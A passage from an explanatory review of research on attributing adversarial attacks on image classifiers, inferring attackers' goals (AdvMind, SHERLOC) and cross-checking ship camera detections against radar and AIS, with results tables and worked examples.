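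The network with co-occurrences also labelled about 6% of untouched photographs as attacks. That rate is far too high where attacks are rare, so attribution has to run after another check that raises far fewer false alarms.

Goebel and colleagues also tried to recover settings between those used in training. They averaged the known settings, weighting each by the probability the network gave it. This worked moderately well for step size. For the number of PGD steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the best typical error was 3.42 steps. If the three numbers were equally common in the test, always answering 12 would give an error of about 3.27, so the network had learned nothing useful about that setting.

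Settings were also the weak point in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), a study from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Dotter, Xie and colleagues attacked three classifiers with three methods and trained a network to recognise the method, the classifier or the settings from the altered image. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the network identified the method in 50% to 78% of cases, against 33% for guessing. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it did so in 66% to 100% of cases, perhaps because a digit's plain background has less detail that could be mistaken for a perturbation. It identified the classifier in 50% to 83% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 84% to 100% on MNIST.

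The network identified attack settings far less reliably. With DeepFool on CIFAR-10, it did no better than guessing. It could distinguish between strengths of one version of the fast gradient sign method about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only at chance level on MNIST. Dotter and colleagues think that some settings change the attack too little to leave a recognisable difference. A defender might therefore lose little by ignoring those settings.

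### The model behind the attack

An attacker without access to the operator's model can calculate a perturbation on a substitute model, because a perturbation made for one model often fools another. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, another study with RED funding, tried to infer details of the model from the perturbation. They trained 135 image classifiers, one for each combination of:

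- five architectures;
- three kernel sizes (the width of the small filters that scan the picture);
- three activation functions (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output);
- three levels of pruning (the share of connections removed from the network).

They attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small network to identify the models' details from the results. In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the architecture was fixed and the network chose the other three details from three options each, so guessing would score 33%. The middle column of results uses perturbations that a denoiser estimated from the altered images.

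| Attack | Altered image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (limit on each pixel) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (searches for a very small change) | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES (estimates gradients from the model's answers) | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square (limit on each pixel) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

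The perturbation from a gradient attack contains a good deal of information about the model, because the gradient is computed from the model's weights. The Square attack uses random search, and its perturbation contains very little, even if the defender has an exact copy. But the attack has to query the model many times, up to 10,000 times per image in Nicholson and Emanuele's experiment. If the attacker queried the operator's own service, the operator may therefore learn more from the access logs than from the image.

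Knowing which model was used to create a perturbation can suggest what the attacker had access to. Suppose a hospital runs an unpublished model with an unusual design, and the perturbation bears marks of that design. The attacker may have obtained the weights or had inside help, so the hospital should look for a leak. If the marks instead fit a model that anyone can download, an outsider could have prepared the attack without any access to the hospital's systems. A match with a version the hospital retired last year would suggest roughly when a copy leaked.

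A match is only circumstantial evidence, because many unrelated models share the same kernel size and activation function. A thief who copied the hospital's model from its answers might have used a different architecture for the copy, and the perturbation would then point to a model the hospital never owned.

Yao and colleagues also showed that an operator can act on this information without knowing who the attacker is. If they know the source model's details, they can switch to a model that differs from it. In the test, transfer attacks reduced accuracy to zero when the operator's model had the same details as the source. Changing the activation function raised it to 50.1%, and changing all three details raised it to 66.3%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs barely changed. The operator would need to have trained the alternative models in advance.

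The technique works poorly on types of attack that differ much from those it was trained on, and it is least accurate on attacks that transfer easily between models. An attacker without access to the operator's model needs an attack that transfers, so the source will often be hardest to identify when the operator most wants to know it. Attacks on models trained to be robust were also harder to trace, apparently because such models have weaker gradients.

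### Whether a toolchain identifies an adversary

DARPA claimed only that the tools "may aid" in identification. How much a tool helps depends mainly on how many people use it. Goebel and colleagues list four free software libraries that contain the standard attacks, and Dotter and colleagues used one of the four to make their attacks. They hoped to distinguish the output of different libraries in later work, which would narrow the possibilities a little. The experiments so far recover the algorithm, some of its settings and some details of the model, which are only part of a toolchain.

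A simple calculation shows the difference between a common tool and a rare one. Let A and B be two equally likely suspects. The odds that A carried out the attack, after the defender has identified the tool, are

P(tool | A) / P(tool | B)

Suppose that A uses PGD in 60% of attacks and B in 50%. Identifying PGD with certainty raises the probability that A was responsible only from 50% to about 55%. If the attack instead came from a private tool that A uses in 60% of attacks and B in only 1%, that probability would be about 98%.

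The first situation has occurred in network security. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) examined recorded traffic from a hacking contest in which teams attacked one another's computers. Several teams had used the same exploit against the same target, which made it difficult to tell which team was behind an attack. This could happen without any team imitating another, because the exploit was available to all of them.

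According to Route Fifty, DARPA's view was that a slightly modified public tool suggests an attacker with the skill to modify it, while an entirely new kind of perturbation may point to a highly skilled attacker with considerable resources. This could narrow a list of suspects, but the inference can easily be wrong, because a beginner can borrow an expert's new tool and an expert can use a public one that is good enough. Dotter and colleagues themselves cite an earlier argument that the sophistication of an attack need not point to a particular actor.

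A private tool would be much better evidence, but a classifier trained on public methods has no class for it and will assign the attack to whichever known method it most resembles, possibly with high confidence. Nicholson and Emanuele propose open-set classification, in which the network learns to label an attack "unknown" when it fits no known class. Dotter and colleagues also call for an "unknown" class, but neither study tested one.

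Gong and colleagues suggest comparing a new attack with a library of old ones and inferring its properties from the closest match. Newer work on detection suggests that different types of attack may leave some of the same traces. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, found that records of how signals flow through a model helped to detect types of attack absent from training. But a trace that all attacks share can't be used to identify which tool produced a given attack.

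An answer of "unknown" could still be useful once an operator has seen several such attacks. If three ships submit images with the same unfamiliar pattern, the database can group them, which gives the crews reason to suspect a single campaign before anyone knows who is behind it. This is probably the most realistic use of RED's database, but it depends on the attacker reusing a tool that few others have and on operators sharing evidence. Naming a person or organisation would take further evidence, such as account records.

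Evidence of an attack can also be lost before anyone examines it. Nicholson and Emanuele extracted attack fingerprints from freshly attacked images, but cameras and websites routinely compress pictures, which can erase much of a perturbation and often the attack's effect with it. Earlier researchers have shown that an attacker who expects this can design a perturbation that survives JPEG compression, but it may look different from those in the classifier's training set. A vessel that sends compressed video ashore should therefore keep the exact pixels its model received, at least whenever the model's answer was in doubt.

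A defender who can see a printed patch doesn't need to estimate a faint perturbation spread across the whole picture, but the printer, the light and the camera angle all alter the patch's pixels. Nicholson and Emanuele tested only one patch method, and they applied it digitally.

Imitation is harder to deal with than any of these. If a defender associates a public tool with a certain group, anyone who wants to incriminate that group can download the tool. A more capable attacker could attack the attribution network, which is a neural network and can presumably be fooled like any other. The attacker could look for a perturbation that makes the victim model err and also makes the attribution network identify somebody else's method. Dotter and colleagues concede that identifying the source model may be impossible if the attacker gains access to the attribution network. They think combining several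 models in one attack would probably confuse the network too. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test attackers who try to disguise their method.

Researchers who trace AI-generated pictures to the model that made them have begun to test their methods against attackers. *SPRINT* (2025) considers both attackers who know the attribution method and attackers who must train a substitute for it. Its own method relies on pixel information that the defender keeps secret. Similar secrecy might help with adversarial examples, but it would be harder to maintain with a shared database, because an attacker might get access through any operator who can query it.

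## Inferring what an attacker knows, can do and wants

A defender who has identified an attack's method still doesn't know its goal. *AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates, while the attack is under way, which wrong answer the attacker is steering the model towards. *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) presents SHERLOC, a method that starts from finished attacks and looks for an attacker who would have produced them.

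The intent that both methods try to infer is the attack's mathematical objective, such as making a face-recognition model output a particular person's name. This is narrower than a motive, so neither method could tell a smuggler from a saboteur if both wanted to hide a boat from a camera.

### The target behind a stream of queries

Pang and colleagues consider a company that lets customers send images to its model over the internet and returns a probability for each label. An attacker with an ordinary account can't compute the model's gradient, because the weights are secret, but can estimate it by asking. They take their current image x, send n copies with a little random noise added, and see which noise raises the probability of the label they want. One common estimate is

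g(x) ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ f(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the noise in the j-th copy, σ sets the size of the noise, and f is the probability of the label the attacker wants. Noise that raises this probability gets more weight in the sum, so the estimate points in a direction that should raise it. The attacker moves the image one step in that direction and starts the next round.

The queries of one round therefore cluster around the image the attacker is working on, and the cluster moves from round to round. AdvMind uses this as follows:

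1. Sort the queries into rounds.
2. Estimate the centre of each cluster.
3. Subtract each centre from the next to get the direction d in which the attacker is moving.
4. For every label c, compute the direction g_c that would lead towards that label, and compare it with d.
5. Convert the comparisons into probabilities, multiply them across rounds, and name a label once its probability is high enough (60% in the tests).

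The comparison in the fourth step is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

score(c) = d · g_c / (‖d‖ ‖g_c‖)

It equals 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The defender has an advantage here because they own the model and can calculate the exact gradients, which the attacker has to estimate.

The attacker could try to make the rounds hard to tell apart. In the tests, each step was ten times as large as the noise, which kept the clusters separate. Pang and colleagues calculate that making the steps and the noise equal in size would raise the bound on the attack's error about tenfold.

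More simply, an attacker can mix in fake queries to pull the estimated centre away from the real one. AdvMind counters this by starting from the median of the round's queries, then correcting it with an average that caps each query's influence at a fixed amount. A fake query very far from the others therefore shifts the estimate hardly more than one at a moderate distance.

AdvMind also alters the model's answers. The directions towards two similar labels, such as cat and dog, may nearly coincide, and then the attacker's movement fits both. For queries near the attacker's image, AdvMind replaces the model's answer with

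f̂(xᵢ) = f(x̃) + G · (xᵢ − x̃)

where x̃ is the estimated centre and G holds one direction for each label. The defender has turned these directions partway towards right angles with one another. An attacker who follows the altered answers takes a more distinctive path for each target.

The distortion has to stay small because an attacker who gets useless answers may stop relying on them. Honest customers whose queries fall in the same region would also receive altered probabilities. Pang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the distortion can change an answer, but their experiments measure the success of attacks and inferences, not service quality for honest customers.

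### How soon AdvMind finds the target

The tests used CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, photographs of skin lesions in seven disease classes, and the faces of 50 people. Each attack ran over ten rounds of 100 queries, and the defender won if it correctly named the target before the attacker had a working image.

A basic version, without the altered answers or the protection against fake queries, won about half the races on the two CIFAR datasets and about 90% on the lesion and face datasets. Pang and colleagues suggest that the directions towards different labels diverge more when images have more pixels. When half the queries were fake, win rates fell by roughly 10 percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and 30 on the others.

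The full version named the right target in about 75% of cases by the third round, after at most 300 queries, even though half the queries were fake. A random guess among the nine possible wrong labels on CIFAR-10 would be right 11% of the time. The attackers almost never finished before the defender identified their target, but most attacks need more than ten rounds, so the defender had time to spare.

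An attacker can defeat AdvMind by sending more fake queries. When fakes made up 60% of the queries on CIFAR-10, AdvMind's success rate fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. But the attack's own success rate fell too, to around zero, because only 40 queries in each round contributed to the attack. The attacker can compensate by sending more queries in total, and Pang and colleagues estimate that adapting to AdvMind takes over 60% more queries.

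Sending 60% more queries adds little to an attacker's bill. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so adding 6,000 queries to an attack of 10,000 would cost about $14. Exposure is probably the bigger problem for the attacker, since a detector has 6,000 more suspicious queries to flag.

AdvMind depends on such a detector to recognise a stream of queries as an attack before it looks for the attack's target. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a surveillance camera also sends hundreds of nearly identical images. Pang and colleagues had thought detection might be straightforward because few honest customers do this. Lee, Fang and Chang also found an easy way around Blacklight, an established detector that finds similar queries by comparing short fingerprints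 of them.

Their own detector first groups similar queries, using randomness that it keeps secret from the attacker. It then checks whether the model's successive answers are related, because an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, whereas a camera sends its next frame regardless of them. The detector detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for other recent detectors.

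Where attackers are rare, a 6% false-positive rate would still mean that most streams sent to AdvMind are innocent, and it might name a "target" for some of them. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Lee and colleagues allow for this in their threat model, but AdvMind assumes a single attacker whose queries the defender can collect.

AdvMind does not help against a patch designed in advance on a substitute model, because such an attack needs no queries to the real one. It also assumes that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. When an attacker does query the real model and has such a target, AdvMind can infer what the attacker wants and what comes next in that attack. A face-recognition service could learn whom the attacker means to impersonate and require a second check on that person's account before the attack succeeds.

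### SHERLOC's three unknowns

Choi and colleagues want to recover all three parts of the threat model from finished attacks: the attacker's knowledge K, capability C and objective O.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies the input x by a table of weights. The attacker believes that the weights are M, possibly wrongly, and adds a perturbation a to the input. If the aim is to push the prediction as far as possible from its original value, the attacker's problem is

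maximise ‖Ma‖²_W, subject to ‖a‖_C ≤ c

The matrix W records how much the attacker cares about each kind of error in the output. The matrix C records how much effort it takes to change the input in each direction, and c is the limit on the attacker's total effort. So the attacker's knowledge K is M, its capability is C and c, and its objective O is W. SHERLOC can also represent an attacker who wants one particular label and can change each part of the input only within an upper and a lower limit.

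The defender has to solve this problem backwards. They observe an attack a_obs and look for the K, C and O that maximise

λ · log p(K, C, O) + log p(a_obs | a*(K, C, O))

where a* is the best attack for an attacker of that description. The second term is high when a* lies close to the observed attack. The first is the prior, the defender's opinion of how plausible such an attacker was beforehand, and λ is the weight it gets. A clumsy attack is weaker evidence about the person behind it, so a defender who expects clumsiness should choose a larger λ. The search is slow because each candidate attacker poses a new optimisation problem, which the program must solve before it can compare the result with the observed attack.

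### Why several attackers fit one attack

With a linear model, the attack alone can't settle who made it. Choi and colleagues prove three statements about any observed attack a:

- For any K and C, some O makes a the attacker's best choice.
- For any K and O, some C does.
- For any C and O, some K does.

This is a strong form of non-identifiability. A defender can be wrong about two of the three unknowns (what the attacker knows, can do and wants) and still find a value for the third that explains the attack perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the first two guesses were right.

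The proof of the first statement begins by rescaling the input so that steps of equal length count equally against the attacker's limit, whatever their direction. The permitted attacks then form a ball, and the best attack points in the direction in which the damage, as the attacker measures it, grows fastest. The defender can choose W to make this any direction, including that of the observed attack. The argument requires M to be invertible, because no attacker has a reason to move in a direction that has no effect on the model.

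The third statement follows in much the same way, with M chosen instead of W. For the second, the published proof uses a capability under which every attack that uses the full budget does equal damage, so the observed attack is one of many best choices. The tie is easy to break by making every other direction use a little more of the budget.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model's score depends on two entries in a form. The attacker believes that their weights are k and wants to raise the score as much as possible, so they maximise k · a subject to a′Ca = 1. The solution is

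a = C⁻¹k / √(k′C⁻¹k)

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed weights k | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cost of changing each entry (the diagonal of C) | 1 and 1 | 4/3 and 2/3 |
| C⁻¹k | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| √(k′C⁻¹k) | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Best attack a | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Attacker B thinks the first entry counts twice as much as the second, but also finds it twice as hard to change. The two differences cancel out, so B submits the same form as A.

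Knowing the attacker's beliefs wouldn't be enough to infer their capability either. Even if the defender knew that k was (1, 1), a capability matrix with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it would also give the attack (0.71, 0.71). An attacker with this capability can raise one entry while lowering the other with half the effort A needs. They have no reason to do so here, and the defender sees only the direction they took.

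If the model is linear, observing more attacks of the same kind doesn't help distinguish attacker A from attacker B. Adding a perturbation a to an input x changes the output by M(x + a) − Mx = Ma, which doesn't depend on x. The best perturbation is therefore the same for every input, and a thousand attacks provide no more information than one. If the model is nonlinear, the effect of a perturbation depends on the input, so A and B would keep making the same choices only if their beliefs differed in the same proportion at every input they attacked.

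### What SHERLOC recovered

Choi and colleagues tested SHERLOC on simulated attackers whose true knowledge, capability and objective they knew. They scored the results on a scale where 1 means exact recovery and 0 means no improvement on a naive baseline. With linear models, the attackers SHERLOC inferred reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often had little in common with the true attacker. On artificial data, the score for capability was 1.00 with two inputs, 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen. The score for the objective fell from 1.00 with two inputs to between 0.1 and 0.3 with four to sixteen.

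The capability scores came from a version of SHERLOC that was also given the eigenvalues of C, so it knew how unevenly the attacker's abilities varied and only had to find the directions in which the attacker was strong or weak. Much of the decline arises because the number of unknown angles grows faster than the number of values in an attack. With two inputs, an attack supplies two numbers and one angle is unknown, whereas with sixteen inputs, it supplies sixteen numbers and 120 angles are unknown.

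Polynomial models, which also use squares and products of the inputs, gave much better results. The table shows their scores on artificial data. The knowledge and capability scores are for models with twelve inputs.

| Attacks observed | Knowledge | Capability | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 5,000 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.948 | 1.000 |

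Knowledge stays near 0.5 however many attacks the defender collects. One likely reason is that an attack depends only on the direction that the attacker's beliefs imply. In the example of the form, an attacker who believed both weights were ten times as large would submit the same entries. This is unfortunate for an operator who suspects a leak, because the attacker's knowledge is what would show whether the attacker has a copy of the model.

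Results on real data were worse. For a polynomial model of pen-drawn digits with sixteen inputs, estimates of the attacker's objective scored 0.87 to 0.95, those of capability 0.19 to 0.49, and those of knowledge between 0.3 and 0.4. For a polynomial model of tumour measurements with thirty inputs, the capability estimate scored −4.4, far worse than the baseline.

The scores on artificial data also somewhat overstate how well SHERLOC would work for a real defender. Choi and colleagues ran several configurations and reported the best score among those that reproduced the attacks well. A real defender can check how well each configuration reproduces the attacks, but can't tell which one comes closest to the true attacker.

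### Defending against the wrong attacker

A defence may work even if it rests on a mistaken picture of the attacker. Choi and colleagues retrained models to withstand the perturbations that an assumed attacker would make. They did this with the defender's initial guess, with the attacker that SHERLOC inferred and with the true attacker, and calculated

gain = (inferred − initial) / (true − initial)

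where each term is the performance of the resulting defence. A gain of 100% means that the inferred attacker was as useful as the true one.

| Part inferred | Model and data | Most that the true attacker could add | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Linear, energy data | 0.14 in R² (share of variation explained) | 99–100% |
| Knowledge | Linear, digits | 6.5 points of probability for the right label | 95–97% |
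| Knowledge | Linear, tumours | 4 points | 89–99% |
| Knowledge | Polynomial, digits | 3 points | 100% |
| Objective | Polynomial, digits | 2–3 points | 72–105% |

In the clearest case, the linear model of digits, SHERLOC recovered almost nothing of what the attacker knew, yet the defence gained 95% to 97% of the possible benefit. This can happen because, as in the example of the form, a model that has learned to withstand the perturbation (0.71, 0.71) is protected against attacker B even if its owner believes the attacker is A.

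The observed attacks accounted for part of the gain. When the program looked for the objective with the usual extra help but without seeing any attacks, it gained only 15% to 20%. These percentages apply to small amounts, however. On the digits, even perfect information about the attacker would have raised the probability of the right label by at most 6.5 points. The table also omits cases where such information would hardly have helped, including the tests on capability, where the possible benefit was generally below two points.

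The substitution works only while the two attackers behave alike. Suppose the true weights in the example are (1, 1) and somebody publishes them. Attacker A learns nothing new and keeps the same attack. Attacker B learns that the first entry is worth less than they thought and switches to the attack (0.5, 1.0). A defender who had assumed the attacker was A would not expect the switch.

Defenders can therefore reasonably use an inferred profile of the attacker to block more of the same attack. The profile is a poor guide to what the attacker will do once circumstances change, such as when an adaptive attacker notices the new defence, and it would be even worse as grounds for accusing anyone.

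### From small models to deep networks

SHERLOC presupposes a good deal that an operator may not have:

- The operator already knows which inputs are attacks.
- They have the clean original of each input.
- They know the form of the attacker's problem, such as whether the attacker wants a particular label, and lack only the values in it.
- All the attacks come from the same attacker, whose knowledge, capability and objective stay the same.
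- The model is simple. The scores above come from linear and polynomial models, and the largest had 32 inputs.

If a detector wrongly flags harmless inputs, SHERLOC will also search for an attacker who explains them. If the original inputs are missing, denoisers like those from DARPA's programme could estimate the perturbation, but any error in the estimate would affect what the defender infers about the attacker. An attacker who tries random changes until one works may use an attack much weaker than the best one, in which case the defender has to rely more on the prior.

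The theorem covers only linear models, so it doesn't prove that attackers on deep networks are non-identifiable. The polynomial results give some reason for optimism, since deep networks are strongly curved and each attack could add information. But the size of the problem makes identification harder. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a full capability matrix for it would have more than 11 billion distinct entries. A defender could greatly simplify the problem by assuming that the attacker can change every pixel by up to the same ε, as many standard attacks do, but this assumption might be false.

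What the attacker knows would probably remain the hardest thing to infer. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function, so no number of attacks could reveal the precise weights of the attacker's copy. At best, the defender could learn how that copy behaves on inputs like those the attacker has used.

AdvMind could handle deep networks and photographs of this size because it had much less to infer. The attacker learns about the model from the defender's answers, so the defender knows what information the attacker has. The objective is one of at most 100 labels, and few of them will fit the attacker's movements. The defender can also control part of what the attacker knows by altering the answers, so that different objectives lead to different behaviour.

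This suggests that operators should try to learn an attacker's objective while they can still interact with the attacker, instead of waiting for the finished attack. An online service often has that opportunity, but a vessel's crew looking at a printed patch does not and has to find the missing information elsewhere.

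## A ship's vision system checked against its other sensors

A vessel's crew can check the same stretch of water with other sensors, though they can't draw out an attacker by altering the model's answers. Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), Walter and colleagues' 2025 defence for the Bauza, compares the camera with radar and with the AIS messages that ships broadcast. When the three disagree about a contact (anything a sensor reports as an object on the water), the software lowers its confidence in that contact.

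### From three sensors to one score

A separate object-detection model reads each of the three displays. For every contact it reports a type, a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software then runs three checks:

1. **Other sensors.** A ship that broadcasts on AIS within radar range should also appear on the radar.
2. **Position.** Radar shows the sea from above and the camera shows it from the deck. The software multiplies a contact's radar coordinates by a 3 × 3 matrix to find where the contact should appear in the camera picture. Because the conversion is inexact, it accepts a match anywhere in a likely area around that point.
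3. **Size.** AIS messages include a ship's length and width, and a small classifier compares them with the size of the radar echo. An attacker might broadcast a tanker's details from the position of a buoy, so that radar and AIS agree on the place. They would still disagree on the size.

The security metric is the model's original confidence C₀ plus a reward or penalty for each check:

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, kept between 0 and 1

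Each s is +1 if the contact passes the check and −1 if it fails, and the developer chooses the sizes δ. Suppose every δ is 0.2 and the camera model reports a boat with a confidence of 0.5. The score then rises to 1 if the boat passes all three checks and falls to 0 if it fails them all. The remote operator sees the score beside the contact, and the software doesn't remove contacts with low scores.

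With three sensors, an operator can often see which one disagrees with the other two and begin to work out what was changed. The score leaves out some of this information because, if the δs are equal, a contact that fails only the position check gets the same score as one that fails only the size check. Displaying the failed check as well would help.

A low score is a reason to look again, and ignoring the contact because of it would be dangerous. A kayak has no AIS and a faint radar echo, so it may score low even though it is real. The same could happen when a patch hides a boat from the camera. The radar contact would then have no match in the camera image, and the software might lower its confidence in the radar, the only sensor still detecting the boat.

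### Results on recordings from the Bauza

The Bauza recorded its radar, AIS, chart and camera displays off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024. Walter and colleagues also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but their measurements come from recorded scenes to which they added attacks.

They measured loss, the gap between the software's confidence c and the truth y, squared and averaged over the contacts:

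loss = average of (c − y)²

The value of y is 1 for a real contact and 0 for an invented one. All the attacks in these tests added invented contacts, so the loss is the average squared confidence in objects that weren't there.

| Test | Loss without cross-checks | Loss with cross-checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, real contacts | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Perturbation that invents radar and AIS contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
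| Patch that invents a camera contact | 0.254 | 0 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0 | 100% |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The published claim is a reduction of up to 35% for perturbations and up to 100% for patches and spoofing. For spoofing, the reduction reaches 100% only when there is a single false signal. Walter and colleagues explain that more signals give the checks more information, which fits the improvement from three signals to five but not the much larger drop from one to three. A likelier explanation is that a single false signal has nothing to confirm it, but when there are three or five, some are close enough together to confirm one another.

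The patch result is easier to accept. The camera model reported objects that neither radar nor AIS confirmed, and all of them ended with a score of 0. Retraining the camera model on examples of patches (adversarial training) reduced the loss by only 22%. The exact zero depends on the size of the penalties, though, and smaller δs would have left some loss with the same checks and attacks.

The perturbation result is weaker than it looks from the 35% figure, because average confidence in the invented contacts fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, still above the 0.3 threshold for reporting a contact. Simply compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the loss by 61%, although less consistently. Compression can also erase small, distant vessels, and it does nothing against false AIS messages. The cross-checks probably did poorly here because the software first combines the three displays into one image,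 so an attacker who can alter that image can invent a radar contact and an AIS contact together.

Cross-checking also has a drawback when there is no attack. On the 300 scenes without one, it raised confidence in real contacts on average, but the range of errors widened from 0.62 to 0.77. A range that wide means at least one real contact ended with a score below 0.23. The model doesn't report contacts that score under 0.3, so the checks must have lowered this one's score.

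None of the measured attacks hid a real boat. Hiding one is more dangerous for a vessel that keeps sailing when its model detects nothing. Walter and colleagues expect their method could also help against such attacks, but they did not measure this.

### When a second check helps

At the online service with ten attacks in a million inputs, a detector that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs gave about one true alarm in a thousand. Suppose the service adds a second, equally good check and sounds the alarm only when both agree. If the checks are independent, the daily figures are

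true alarms: 10 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 9.8

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The share of true alarms rises from about 0.1% to 9.8 / 109.8, or about 9%. The service now catches slightly fewer attacks, 98% instead of 99%. A third independent check would cut false alarms to about one a day, and roughly nine in ten alarms would then be true.

The two checks are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Fog can break this condition by blurring the camera picture for both checks at once. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the service would have 5,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.2% of its alarms would be true.

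Reifschneider's harbour defence is designed to catch disguised attack boats by comparing the vessel type the camera model reports with how the vessel moves. One check flags a boat moving too fast for its type, and the other flags a boat approaching the protected site too fast for its type. In simulations where boats disguised as pleasure craft headed directly for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the approach check flagged about 95% of them and the speed check about 12%.

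Among 757 harmless encounters, the speed check raised 21 false alarms, and the approach check falsely flagged about 4% of encounters. If the two checks had been independent, they would have shared about one false alarm, but they shared 16. This is presumably because both use the same track, and a pleasure boat heading quickly for the harbour sets off both. Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm would have reduced the speed check's false alarms only from 21 to 16.

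Reifschneider's combined system instead raises an alarm when either check does, because each catches approaches that the other misses. It flagged 4.9% of all harmless encounters and 12.3% of those with pleasure craft, the disguise that a fast attack boat would most plausibly use. Repainting a boat isn't enough to defeat the system, because the attacker also has to move like the vessel they imitate, and a slow approach gives the harbour more time to respond. These figures come from recorded AIS tracks with simulated attacks added at the end, so real radar data may give different results.

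Two checks can also be linked because they use the same map. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* describes a method that matches the shoreline, buoys and beacons on a ship's radar to those on the ship's electronic chart. This gives the ship a position reference that doesn't depend on satellite signals. But if the chart is out of date, every check that relies on it can fail at the same time, even though all the sensors are working.

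The most serious common cause is an attacker who reaches both sensors. The Bauza sends all its displays to the control room over one link, so someone who controlled that link could alter them consistently. It therefore makes sense to look for vulnerabilities in remote operating centres as well as on vessels, as a project at the University of Plymouth did. The calculation above also assumes that attacks get past each check by chance. An adaptive attacker who knows about both checks will prepare an attack that passes both, and the 98% figure then no longer applies.

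### False data that stays within the limits

Sensors never agree exactly, so every cross-check has to tolerate small differences. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies what an attacker can do within that tolerance when road vehicles share what their sensors detect. The attacker is a legitimate member of the group, so checking the sender's identity doesn't help.

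Earlier defences look for large discrepancies, such as a car that one vehicle reports and another can't see. Zhang and colleagues made small changes to the reported positions of real cars and kept them consistent over time. No single report was wrong enough to raise an alarm. But the receiving vehicle used the whole series of reports to predict where a car was going, and could brake for a danger that didn't exist. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. A new check that focuses on the objects most likely to affect the vehicle's next decision caught 58% to 84%, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

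A ship could face the same problem if false AIS positions stayed close to the radar echo. One remedy is to test many reports together. Suppose genuine AIS positions scatter around the radar position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and an attacker shifts every report 10 metres to the east. A single shifted report would look normal, but the average of 100 independent reports should vary by only about 2 metres, so the shift would stand out.

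This takes time, and it shows only that the error is systematic, since a misaligned radar would also produce a steady shift. The operator could check whether other ships are displaced too, because a misaligned radar should shift all of them, while an attacker may have falsified only one.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Dirt, bad weather, a failing sensor or a kind of boat missing from the model's training data can make sensors disagree. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, gives the example of a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection that cause the same perception failure.

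How easily an operator can tell an attack from random noise depends on what the operator measures. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random noise with computed perturbations on two driving models. The two had almost the same effect on stop-sign detection, with a standard accuracy score of 70% under random noise and 73% under the fast gradient sign method. In estimates of the distance to a car less than 20 metres ahead, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres, the fast gradient sign method 18 metres, and a stronger attack 34 metres. A huge error from a faint change in the image is therefore evidence of a deliberate attack. To notice the error, the operator needs the true distance from another source, such as radar.

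The operator can easily check some possible causes at sea. If the operator turns the camera, salt on the lens stays in the same part of the picture, while a patch stays on the boat. Fog should affect every camera in the area. The operator can also digitally cover an odd-looking part of the hull and run the model again. If the model then detects the boat, the pattern on the hull caused the miss, although an unusual but innocent paint scheme could also do this.

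When false data may have arrived through a network, software logs are more useful than sensor readings alone. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, study systems that manage rooftop solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. In weak sunlight, some electrical faults go unnoticed because the current is too small to blow a fuse, and their effects can then resemble those of an attack. Analysts usually combine measurements and logs by hand, which is slow.

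Ahsan and colleagues automate part of this work. They trace the program variable that held the suspicious measurement back to where the data entered the program and forward to the command it influenced. They then compare this path with logged events typical of particular attacks or faults. On a ship, the same approach could show that a contact on the operator's display never passed through the radar's own processor, in which case its origin would need to be explained.

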